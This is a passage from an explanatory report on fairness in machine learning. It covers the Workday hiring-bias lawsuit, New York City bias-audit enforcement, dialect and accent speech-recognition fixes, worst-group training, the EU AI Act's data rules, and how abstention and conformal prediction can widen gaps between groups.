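The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces. A tool trained this way could mark down people who differ from current staff. Workday disputes the allegation, and told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements and are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Such tools could still discriminate through proxies for those characteristics, but the audits of general language models are not evidence that Workday's products do.

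Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that seem neutral but fall more heavily on one group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025) explains that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software takes part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The order allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. At that stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations, and the order's only direct effect was to let them notify others who might want to join.

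Several rulings in 2026 kept the case alive:

- In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, as HR Dive reported.
- In June, she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state. Lawyers at Duane Morris, Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that she also let one plaintiff argue that the tools use signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability.
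- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings found that the software discriminated. To win the age claim, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained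 did not include it. If so, the plaintiffs have the same problem as auditors whose records lack group labels.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People presumably joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so their reports would look much the same even if the features had raised the rejection rate. A useful comparison would include successful applicants. The hearing on both of Workday's filings is set for 9 March 2027.

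Private lawsuits like this one matter more now that the federal government is pulling back from such cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

### New York City's bias-audit law

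New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an independent audit every year of automated tools used in hiring or promotion, so that employers check for disparities before anyone sues. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates as the four-fifths rule does.

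A gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants means a selection-rate ratio of 0.96 if the tool selects 50% of White applicants, but 0.79 if it selects 10%. Unlike a name-swap audit, this calculation can detect the effects of proxies, but it can also reflect real differences in applicants' qualifications.

Many screening tools may fall outside New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several could decide that it needs no audit. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not test for the age discrimination alleged against Workday.

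In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing two years of the city's work. City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

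The city has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

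## What better data and changed training objectives achieve

An audit can show that a system serves a group badly, but the right repair depends on the cause. If the training data contains too few examples from the group, adding more can fix the problem. If the model is compromising between groups, it needs a different training objective or the ability to learn a separate rule for each group. If the labels are unfair, neither adding data nor changing the objective or model in these ways will correct them.

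### Collecting the missing speech

In 2023 Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, announced a project to record African American English (AAE). *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (Heldreth, 2023) described it as the first of its kind. Many Black users change how they talk to a device, so a company's own recordings contain little natural AAE. The team therefore recruited speakers at community events, and in June 2025 Howard released 600 hours of speech from 32 states. Howard owns the collection and at first offered it only to historically Black colleges and universities, although Google may also use it to improve its products. The release gives no error rates, so it does not show how much the recordings help.

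In *Accented Speech Recognition*, Aksënova, Chen and colleagues (2022) added about 45 hours of accented speech to a Google model's training data. The word error rate (WER) on accented speech fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while the rate on ordinary short queries stayed at 6.7%.

They also trained a model first on untranscribed YouTube audio, then on some transcribed YouTube speech. Its error rate for AAE speakers fell from 16.6% to 14.0% in Washington and from 24.7% to 20.3% in Princeville, where AAE features are densest. The difference between the two error rates shrank from 8.1 to 6.3 percentage points, but their ratio barely changed (1.49 to 1.45). Synthetic speech was less useful. In a separate test, adding 100,000 hours of it lowered the error rate in Washington but raised it slightly in Princeville, from 23.0% to 23.4%.

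A cheaper approach is to search existing recordings for the missing dialect. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a classifier that picks out AAE speech for further training. Training on this speech cut the gap in word error rate between AAE and mainstream American English by about 38.5%.

Figures for single accents show how uneven the gains can be. *AfriSpeech-200* (2023) compares Whisper as released with a version fine-tuned (trained further) on African-accented English:

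| Speaker's accent | Training recordings | WER as released | WER after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 14,233 | 32.7% | 21.8% |
| Igbo | 8,068 | 33.8% | 19.7% |
| Swahili | 5,484 | 19.2% | 18.1% |
| Ijaw | 2,371 | 36.4% | 23.8% |
| Zulu | 1,309 | 22.3% | 23.7% |
| Setswana | 1,275 | 20.8% | 23.4% |

The gap between the highest and lowest of these rates fell from 17.2 to 5.7 points. Results got slightly worse for the two accents with the fewest recordings, but this may be chance, since they had only 156 and 96 test recordings. Results for Ijaw speakers improved a lot despite few recordings of them, possibly because the model learned pronunciations they share with the Yoruba and Igbo speakers, who also come from Nigeria.

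Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other speech. Coats (2026), in *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, fine-tuned six Whisper models on 344 hours of conversations recorded across the American South between 1969 and 1983. The models' error rates fell by an average of 37% on similar recordings, and they also improved on AAE. But the original models were generally better on the read sentences in Common Voice. A company that replaced its only model with one of these would help some customers but make recognition less accurate for others.

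The gains can be large for whole languages too. *WAXAL* (2026), which describes a collection covering 27 African languages, reports that fine-tuning cut average error rates by up to 58% for Whisper-large-v3 but only 17% for Meta's MMS, which already covered more than 1,000 languages.

### Equal hours, unequal results

If scarcity were the whole problem, equal amounts of data should give roughly equal results. Irish is a good test because it has three main dialects and no spoken standard. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same speech model on different mixes of Ulster, Connacht and Munster speech. The smaller of two balanced sets had 16 hours of each dialect and about five hours from non-native speakers. The larger set added 30 hours of each dialect.

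| Training data | Ulster WER | Connacht WER | Munster WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small balanced set | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Small set plus 30 hours of Ulster | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| Small set plus 30 hours of Connacht | 34.9% | 28.8% | 26.3% |
| Small set plus 30 hours of Munster | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Large balanced set | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |
| Large set without Ulster | 46.1% | 28.0% | 22.8% |
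| Large set without Connacht | 29.4% | 30.5% | 24.3% |
| Large set without Munster | 29.2% | 29.2% | 35.8% |

Ulster speakers had the highest error rate with both balanced sets. Nearly tripling the data reduced errors for everyone but narrowed the gap between Ulster and Munster only from 6.7 to 6.3 points. Adding 30 hours of only Ulster speech still left a gap of 5.2 points.

This is partly because dialects share patterns unequally. Connacht speakers gained about as much from Munster recordings as from Connacht ones, so a balanced set effectively gives them more than a third of the useful data. Ulster speakers depend more on their own recordings. Munster speakers do too, yet they had the lowest error rates, so distance between dialects cannot be the full explanation. The test set was also small, at 2.5 hours for all three dialects, and some of its speakers may have been harder to understand.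 Lonergan and colleagues concluded that they should collect more Ulster speech, which means aiming for equal error rates instead of equal hours.

Changing the training method does not easily make up for missing recordings. *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)* (2026) describes attempts to give a synthetic voice an Ulster accent. The voice's training data had 8,451 clips that leaned towards Munster pronunciation and 229 that leaned towards Ulster. None of the attempts reduced the voice's Munster accent, and further training on the Ulster clips made the voice worse without changing its dialect.

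Mojarad and Tang suggest choosing recordings that contain the features that cause errors, such as a missing "is" or "are", instead of adding dialect speech indiscriminately. They did not test this, but it could make a small budget for collecting recordings more effective.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

More data of the same mix cannot remove a compromise, but a developer can change how much each group counts. Reweighting multiplies the smaller group's loss by a factor w:

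weighted loss = (1 − s) × loss of A + w × s × loss of B

where s is group B's share of the data. Setting w to (1 − s) / s gives both groups equal influence. If B makes up 5% of the data, w is 19, which on average has the same effect as drawing each of B's examples 19 times as often.

Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

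worst-group loss = max over groups g of (average loss of g)

In practice, training keeps raising the weight of groups with high losses, so the weights follow the errors instead of the group sizes.

The earlier lending example shows the difference. The true cut-offs are 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B, and the model must use one cut-off for everyone. With 9,500 applicants from A and 500 from B, the objectives give:

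| Objective | Cut-off | A's error | B's error | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, or w below 19 | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 100 |
| Reweighting with w = 19 | Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0% to 20% | 20% to 0% | 100 to 1,900 |
| Reweighting with w above 19 | 0.3 | 20% | 0% | 1,900 |
| Worst-group training | 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |

Reweighting works badly here. With a weight of exactly 19, moving the cut-off helps one group as much as it hurts the other, so the value of the objective doesn't change. Any other weight puts all the errors on one group. Worst-group training sets the cut-off at 0.4, because moving it in either direction would raise one group's error above 10%.

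Equality in this example means that the lender approves 50 more members of B who will repay, but also 950 members of A who will default. If the law and the data allow separate cut-offs, the lender can avoid errors in both groups. Worst-group training therefore makes most sense when the law or the data prevents a model from treating the groups separately.

An objective that minimizes the error rate of the worst-performing group can also waste training on a group whose errors cannot be reduced further. Suppose recordings from one group are so noisy that no model can get below a 30% error rate. Once the model reaches 30% for that group, lowering another group's error rate from 25% to 10% does not improve the objective.

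### Models that fit every training example

Worst-group training is harder with large networks than in the lending example, because large networks can learn every training example almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero for every group, which leaves almost no error to correct.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to sort 162,770 photographs of celebrities by hair colour. They divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and sex, the smallest being 1,387 photographs of blond men. Most blond people in the photographs were women, so a network could use a person's sex as a shortcut. The researchers tried training with the usual settings, with a strong penalty on large weights, and with early stopping, which ends training before the network has memorised the examples.

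| Training method | Average accuracy on new photographs | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, usual settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Worst-group, early stopping | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, both methods classified at least 99.9% of every group's training photographs correctly but misclassified most new photographs from the worst group. With the strong penalty, the network could no longer fit every training example. Ordinary training then lost accuracy on the rare group, while worst-group training preserved it. Average accuracy fell by a few points, far less than in the lending example, because hair is visible in everyone's photograph and one rule can work for all four groups.

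The researchers also proposed an adjustment for scarcity, which adds a margin to each group's training loss:

adjusted loss of g = average training loss of g + C / √(number of examples from g)

The developer chooses the constant C. With 9,500 examples from A and 500 from B, B's margin is 4.4 times as large as A's, so training pushes the loss on B lower to allow for worse results on new cases.

Worst-group training needs a group label for every training example, although the model doesn't need these labels once it is in use. Many collections of speech recordings and skin images lack them, and if a developer chooses the wrong groups, the training may not protect any of the people who need it.

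### Retraining only the last layer

A simpler method needs far fewer group labels, because only a small separate dataset has to be labelled. The developer trains a network as usual, then retrains only its last layer on that dataset, which has equal numbers of examples from each group. The method is meant for networks that have already learned the useful features but rely too much on a shortcut when combining them. It may therefore help a network that uses sex to predict hair colour, but it cannot help one that never learned to distinguish the sounds of an accent.

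Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining sometimes seemed to work even without a balanced set. They found that the benefit came mainly from better group balance. When the separate set had the same mix of groups as the training data, retraining the last layer did not improve on ordinary training.

Some versions create this balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting gives more weight to examples that the original model found difficult:

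weight of an example ∝ e^(−γ × probability the model gave to the correct label)

This formula leaves out a correction for how common each label is. If γ is 4, an example whose label the model gave a probability of 10% counts about 25 times as much as one whose label it gave 90%. Rare groups tend to contain more difficult examples, so their influence grows. But a mislabelled example also looks difficult, so this method can amplify labelling mistakes.

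*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that the simpler method of retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy for the worst group more than worst-group training of the whole network did. Worst-group training raised it from 39.6% to 47.0% on the celebrity photographs and from 51.6% to 73.8% on a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, while reweighting did not raise it. The 47.0% is far below the 86.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reached on the same celebrity photographs, a sign of how much worst-group training depends on its settings.

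### Fairness objectives tested on accents

Real accents are a harder test than hair colour. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* compares several objectives on 40 hours of conversation covering 26 accent groups. One objective, spectral decoupling, penalises extreme raw scores to discourage overconfidence. The combined objective adds together ordinary training, worst-group training, spectral decoupling and a method that looks for patterns common to all groups. The average below gives every accent equal weight, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates.

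| Objective | Whisper-large, average WER | Whisper-large, gap | Meta's SeamlessM4T-large, average WER | SeamlessM4T-large, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.3% | 114.0 points | 65.3% | 52.7 points |
| Ordinary | 26.7% | 30.1 points | 29.4% | 43.3 points |
| Worst-group | 33.3% | 37.6 points | 28.1% | 36.0 points |
| Spectral decoupling | 35.7% | 31.5 points | 26.3% | 28.5 points |
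| Combined | 24.1% | 30.8 points | 27.1% | 37.6 points |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on accented speech, rather than from changing the training objective. Worst-group training alone gave a higher average error rate than ordinary fine-tuning in all five sizes of Whisper, but a lower one in both sizes of SeamlessM4T. The combined objective gave the lowest average error rate in every size of Whisper, but it narrowed the gap between groups, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, in only one of the five.

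Small differences between such results may be due to chance in training. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned one speech model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobooks, changing only the random seed, which affects things such as the order of the examples. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice and up to 4.68 for Black speakers in Fair-Speech. The usual check, choosing the version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks, would have selected the one with the highest error rate on Common Voice.

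They measured inequality with

normalised gap = (highest group WER − lowest group WER) / overall WER

For ethnic groups, the difference between two models trained once each had to be more than 0.30, or 3 percentage points at an overall error rate of 10%, to exceed what a change of random seed could produce. This threshold is rough because it comes from only six runs, and Ginjala and colleagues advise estimating it again for each type of system. Training on 960 hours of more varied data reduced the effect of the seed on most measures but did not remove it.

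### Two attempted repairs for skin models

Fine-tuning on a few hundred varied photographs closed the measured gap for two models in the Diverse Dermatology Images study. Other teams have changed the model as well as the data, but their test sets are too small to show whether the changes worked.

Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026), in *LesionTABE*, tried to make a model ignore skin tone. During training, a second network tries to identify the skin tone from the model's internal representation, and the model learns to make this impossible while still diagnosing the lesion. They trained it on Fitzpatrick 17k and tested it on a Brazilian collection, using the score

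fairness = average over diagnoses of (lowest share identified in any skin tone group / highest share identified in any skin tone group)

The score, where 1 means equal results, rose from 0.42 for a standard network to 0.56. Part of the rise came from using features already trained on skin images, which gave a score of 0.47 without the attempt to hide skin tone.

The Brazilian collection has 1,090 malignant images, but only five show type V skin and one shows type VI. If the researchers scored each type separately, as their table of counts suggests, that one image has a large effect on the score. Suppose the model detects 80% of cancers on every other skin type, and the ratio for benign lesions is 0.8. The score is then 0.8 if the model detects the single type VI cancer and 0.4 if it misses it. Detecting that cancer in two more of the five training runs would raise the average score by 0.16,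 which is more than the reported gain.

The results for telling eczema from psoriasis are mixed. On a separate collection with only 56 images of psoriasis, a similar score rose from 0.64 to 0.80. But on held-out images from Fitzpatrick 17k, it fell from 0.73 to 0.59, with a spread of 0.34 between runs.

Hiding group membership can also backfire. *ACES* (2026) reports that weakening the accent information inside a speech model sometimes widened the gap between accents. The lending example suggests this happens because a model that cannot tell the groups apart has to use one rule for both. Human listeners also need to recognise an accent to know which word a vowel belongs to.

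*Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology*, a study of SkinGPT-4, reports "robust fairness" after the researchers added a new classifier and trained it on 600 cases balanced across the six skin types. The best version's parity scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. But each skin type had only 100 cases, spread over six disease categories. If the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing, each type would have 20 test cases. Getting 17 of 20 right gives a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 95%, so differences of the reported size could easily be chance.

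The paper is also inconsistent. Its abstract gives an average parity of 0.75 and a largest difference of 0.21, but its results section gives 0.531 and 0.500. It defines parity as a difference between groups, so 0 would be ideal, but it treats scores near 0.9 as good. The introduction describes a loss weighted by skin tone, while the methods section describes extra sampling of rare diseases. The study therefore does not establish that its changes made diagnosis fairer.

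### Why unfair labels survive

All these methods treat the label as the right answer. In the earlier hiring example, where a firm hired 80% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women, giving women's records more weight would raise women's scores no more than collecting extra records did. Worst-group training also measures losses against the firm's decisions, so a model that copied those decisions perfectly would have no loss left to reduce.

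Balancing by sex and hiring decision together does change the scores. Giving equal weight to hired men, rejected men, hired women and rejected women produces a score of 86% for qualified men and 73% for qualified women. But these weights depend only on how many men and women the firm hired and rejected, so they would be the same if women's lower hiring rate had reflected real differences in qualifications. A developer who uses them is assuming that the lower rate came from bias, which the records cannot show. Correcting the labels requires outside evidence, such as new transcripts by people who know the dialect or interviews with applicants whom recruiters would have rejected.

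### What the EU AI Act asks of training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and many AI medical devices, but not general transcription software. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

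The article does not require equal numbers from each group, and the Irish results suggest that equal numbers would be a poor target. It covers how data is labelled as well as how it is collected, but a hiring record can accurately show a recruiter's decision and still be unfair. To help with missing group labels, the article lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

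Under the original Act, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for hiring and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The dates that apply depend on the amendment's final text.

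## What happens when uncertain cases are withheld or flagged

One safeguard, called abstention or selective classification, is to let a model answer only when it is confident and pass the other cases to a person. This usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for the group the model already performs worst on.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers about group A and 100 about group B, and its developer withholds every answer below a set confidence.

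| | Right answers | Right and confident | Wrong answers | Wrong and confident | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 850 | 100 | 20 | 90% | 97.7% |
| Group B | 60 | 30 | 40 | 25 | 60% | 54.5% |
| Everyone | 960 | 880 | 140 | 45 | 87.3% | 95.1% |

Abstention raises a group's accuracy only if it keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. For group A, it keeps 94% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. For group B, it keeps 50% of the right answers and 62.5% of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls. A developer who checks only the bottom row of the table will miss this, because that row shows a clear improvement.

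The 54.5% covers only the answers the model still gives. It withholds 13% of its answers about A and 45% of those about B, so the outcome for B depends heavily on who decides those cases instead. Of the 45 withheld answers about B, 30 were right. Withholding therefore benefits B overall only if the person taking over gets more than two thirds of these cases right, compared with more than 38% for A.

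### Experiments and theory

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five data sets in which models tend to learn shortcuts. In one, models had to detect fluid around the lung from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may be undiagnosed and so need the model most.

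As the models withheld more answers, average accuracy rose on all five data sets, but the results for the worst-served group varied. Its accuracy fell on the celebrity photographs described earlier and showed no steady trend on the chest X-rays, bird photographs and online comments. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model withheld half of its answers. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95% over the same range.

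The researchers compared each model with an imaginary one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the example above, this would raise B's accuracy to about 81%. For the worst group, the real models did substantially worse than the imaginary ones.

To explain the results, they define the margin of an answer. For a yes-or-no question where the model gives its answer probability p,

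confidence = ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

margin = confidence if the answer is right, −confidence if it is wrong

Confidence is 0 at a probability of 50% and about 1 at 88%. With a threshold of τ, the model withholds answers with margins between −τ and τ, so

accuracy = share with margin of at least τ / (share with margin of at least τ + share with margin of −τ or less)

Jones and colleagues prove that, for certain distributions of margins, raising the threshold steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or above, and steadily lowers it otherwise. The proof covers distributions that are symmetric and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. A bell curve meets both conditions. The table shows three bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

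| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Accuracy improves in the first two rows, but the gap between them still grows from 24 to 27 points.

Real margins are often lopsided, and the theorem does not cover such cases. On the bird photographs and chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, but the group had a long tail of confident errors, and its accuracy rose and then fell as more cases were withheld. Group B in the first example also loses accuracy despite starting at 60%.

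Abstention did help every group when the researchers first used worst-group training, which made accuracy similar across groups. This suggests closing the accuracy gap before adding abstention, but worst-group training requires group labels. The experiments also used data sets on which models were already known to rely on shortcuts, so the results show that abstention can widen gaps, but not how often it does.

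### Later tests

The choice of confidence score also affects who gets an answer. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compared two scores on the same bird photographs, using models that match images with text. One score was the gap between the model's two highest raw scores, and the other was the highest raw score alone. When the models answered 80% of cases, the share answered differed between groups by 2.5 to 5.5 times as much with the gap as with the highest score. But using the highest score increased the overall error rate, and on another data set it raised the error rate in the worst-served setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, so switching scores is not a dependable fix.

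In a test of commercial systems, the main problem was lost service rather than wrong answers. For *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 requests for a digital assistant, each in 51 languages, to models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. They accepted an answer only if its probability was at least 90%. OpenAI's model correctly interpreted "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but the probabilities were 98%, 52% and 30%, so only the English speaker would have received an automatic reply. When a model correctly interpreted a request in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. At most 8.2% of the accepted answers in any language were wrong.

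When each language had its own threshold, aimed at a 5% error rate, the models still answered 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points more of the requests in English than in the average other language. Capping every group's error rate generally has this effect because, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out, a group with more errors will receive fewer answers. Translating requests into English nearly closed the gap at the 90% threshold, but the models still answered English requests more often at the 5% error target.

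Withholding uncertain answers can leave a system answering very few questions in some languages. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven openly available language models on school and university questions in 16 African languages. If a model withheld its least confident answers until its error rate matched its own rate in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. If its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 50.8%. Recalibration cut the average calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not raise the share answered, because it did not change how the answers ranked by confidence. Confidence may be a poor guide because the questions are harder for the models in these languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, confidence was almost as poor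 a guide in English.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of withholding an answer, a model can return several. Conformal prediction builds a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a skin model, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 labelled photographs that the model has not trained on.
2. Score each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
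3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. (With n photographs and an allowed error rate α, this is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For a new photograph, return every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If the model rates a photograph 55% mole, 30% melanoma and 15% eczema, the set contains mole and melanoma.

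If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which gives the guarantee. This holds even for a poor model, although its prediction sets will be large.

However, the argument assumes that the new patient is drawn at random from all patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. The prediction sets could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients but only 62% of Black patients, and the overall rate would still be 90.5%.

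The measured gap on real skin images is much smaller. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) applied the method to Fitzpatrick 17k. The prediction sets contained the correct condition for 90% of images overall and 86% for the skin type with the lowest rate. But the average set listed 27 of the 114 conditions, too many to give a doctor much help.

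### What separate thresholds cost

The obvious fix is to calculate a threshold for each group from that group's own examples. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) describes an early attempt, grouping by Fitzpatrick skin type. In the later test by Kaur and colleagues, this method gave 86% coverage for the worst-covered skin type.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* shows why the repair can fail. The study used 4,591 American adults from a Pew Research Center panel and predicted which of five answers each would give about AI's likely impact. Over 100 random splits of the data, overall coverage was 90.5%, against a target of 90%. Within each split, the best- and worst-covered of 12 groups, defined by race and education, differed by 13.5 points on average. Much of that gap is due to chance, because some groups had only a few dozen people in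 each test set. When each group's coverage was averaged over all the splits, the gap was 5.6 points. Black college graduates had the lowest coverage (86.7%), followed by Hispanic college graduates (88.7%), while the best-covered group had 92.3%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group widened the average gap to 14.7 points and made the sets slightly larger. The smallest group had 32 people for setting its threshold, and the largest had 355. A group's true coverage typically varies by about 5 points from one sample to another with 32 people, and by 1.6 points with 355. Coverage for Black college graduates rose to 92.5%, above the target, but their sets grew by an average of 0.44 answers. Moving small groups' thresholds towards the overall one brought the gap back to 13.3 points, but this was no real improvement on a single threshold and lost the formal guarantee.

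Equal coverage can also make people's decisions less equal. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, recruited 600 people for three tasks and randomly assigned them to work with or without a model's prediction sets. The researchers measured the benefit for each group of people shown in the task by dividing the odds of a right answer with the sets by the odds without them. The last two columns give the ratio of the most-helped group's benefit to the least-helped group's, where 1 means equal benefit.

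| Task | Difference in set size, one threshold | Difference in set size, separate thresholds | Benefit ratio, one threshold | Benefit ratio, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

The developer can reach 90% for a group on which the model performs poorly only by giving that group longer lists, which help people less. Some of the estimates for single groups were not statistically significant, but the results were in the same direction for all three tasks.

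In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with language models in place of people and added a fourth task. Using a separate threshold for each group never gave the most equal benefits, but benefits were more equal when set sizes were similar across groups. They recommend setting a threshold for each cluster of similarly difficult answers and applying it to all groups. The results with language models matched the human results in direction but not in size, so this recommendation still needs testing on people.

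### Withholding or flagging under UK equality law

A developer can also show every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) assess both flagging and withholding under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They conclude that both risk unlawful discrimination but that flagging is legally preferable.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think neither withholding nor flagging uncertain cases is likely to count as direct discrimination, because a model's uncertainty is too loosely tied to any one characteristic. The greater risk is indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

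If a bank withholds uncertain credit predictions and its model is more often uncertain about an underrepresented group, more of that group's members will face a slower manual review that varies with the loan officer. The bank could say it wants to prevent mistakes, but it would have to show that withholding predictions does so and that no less discriminatory measure would work. Sargeant and colleagues list recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and flags as possible alternatives. The experiments above suggest that the first two may achieve little.

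Flagging is easier to justify because everyone goes through the same process and the loan officer still sees the prediction. But an officer might see a flag on a favourable prediction and refuse the loan out of caution or prejudice. If flags led to such refusals more often for a protected group, flagging could be unlawful too. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides of a model's advice are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups.

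A flagged answer can also be more likely to be wrong for one group than for another. In the first example, 80 of the 130 uncertain answers about group A are wrong, but only 15 of the 45 about group B. An officer who reversed every flagged yes-or-no prediction would raise A's accuracy from 90% to 93% and lower B's from 60% to 45%. The 25 confident errors about B would not be flagged.

Public bodies must also consider equality before they adopt a system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. The court did not require proof that the software was biased.

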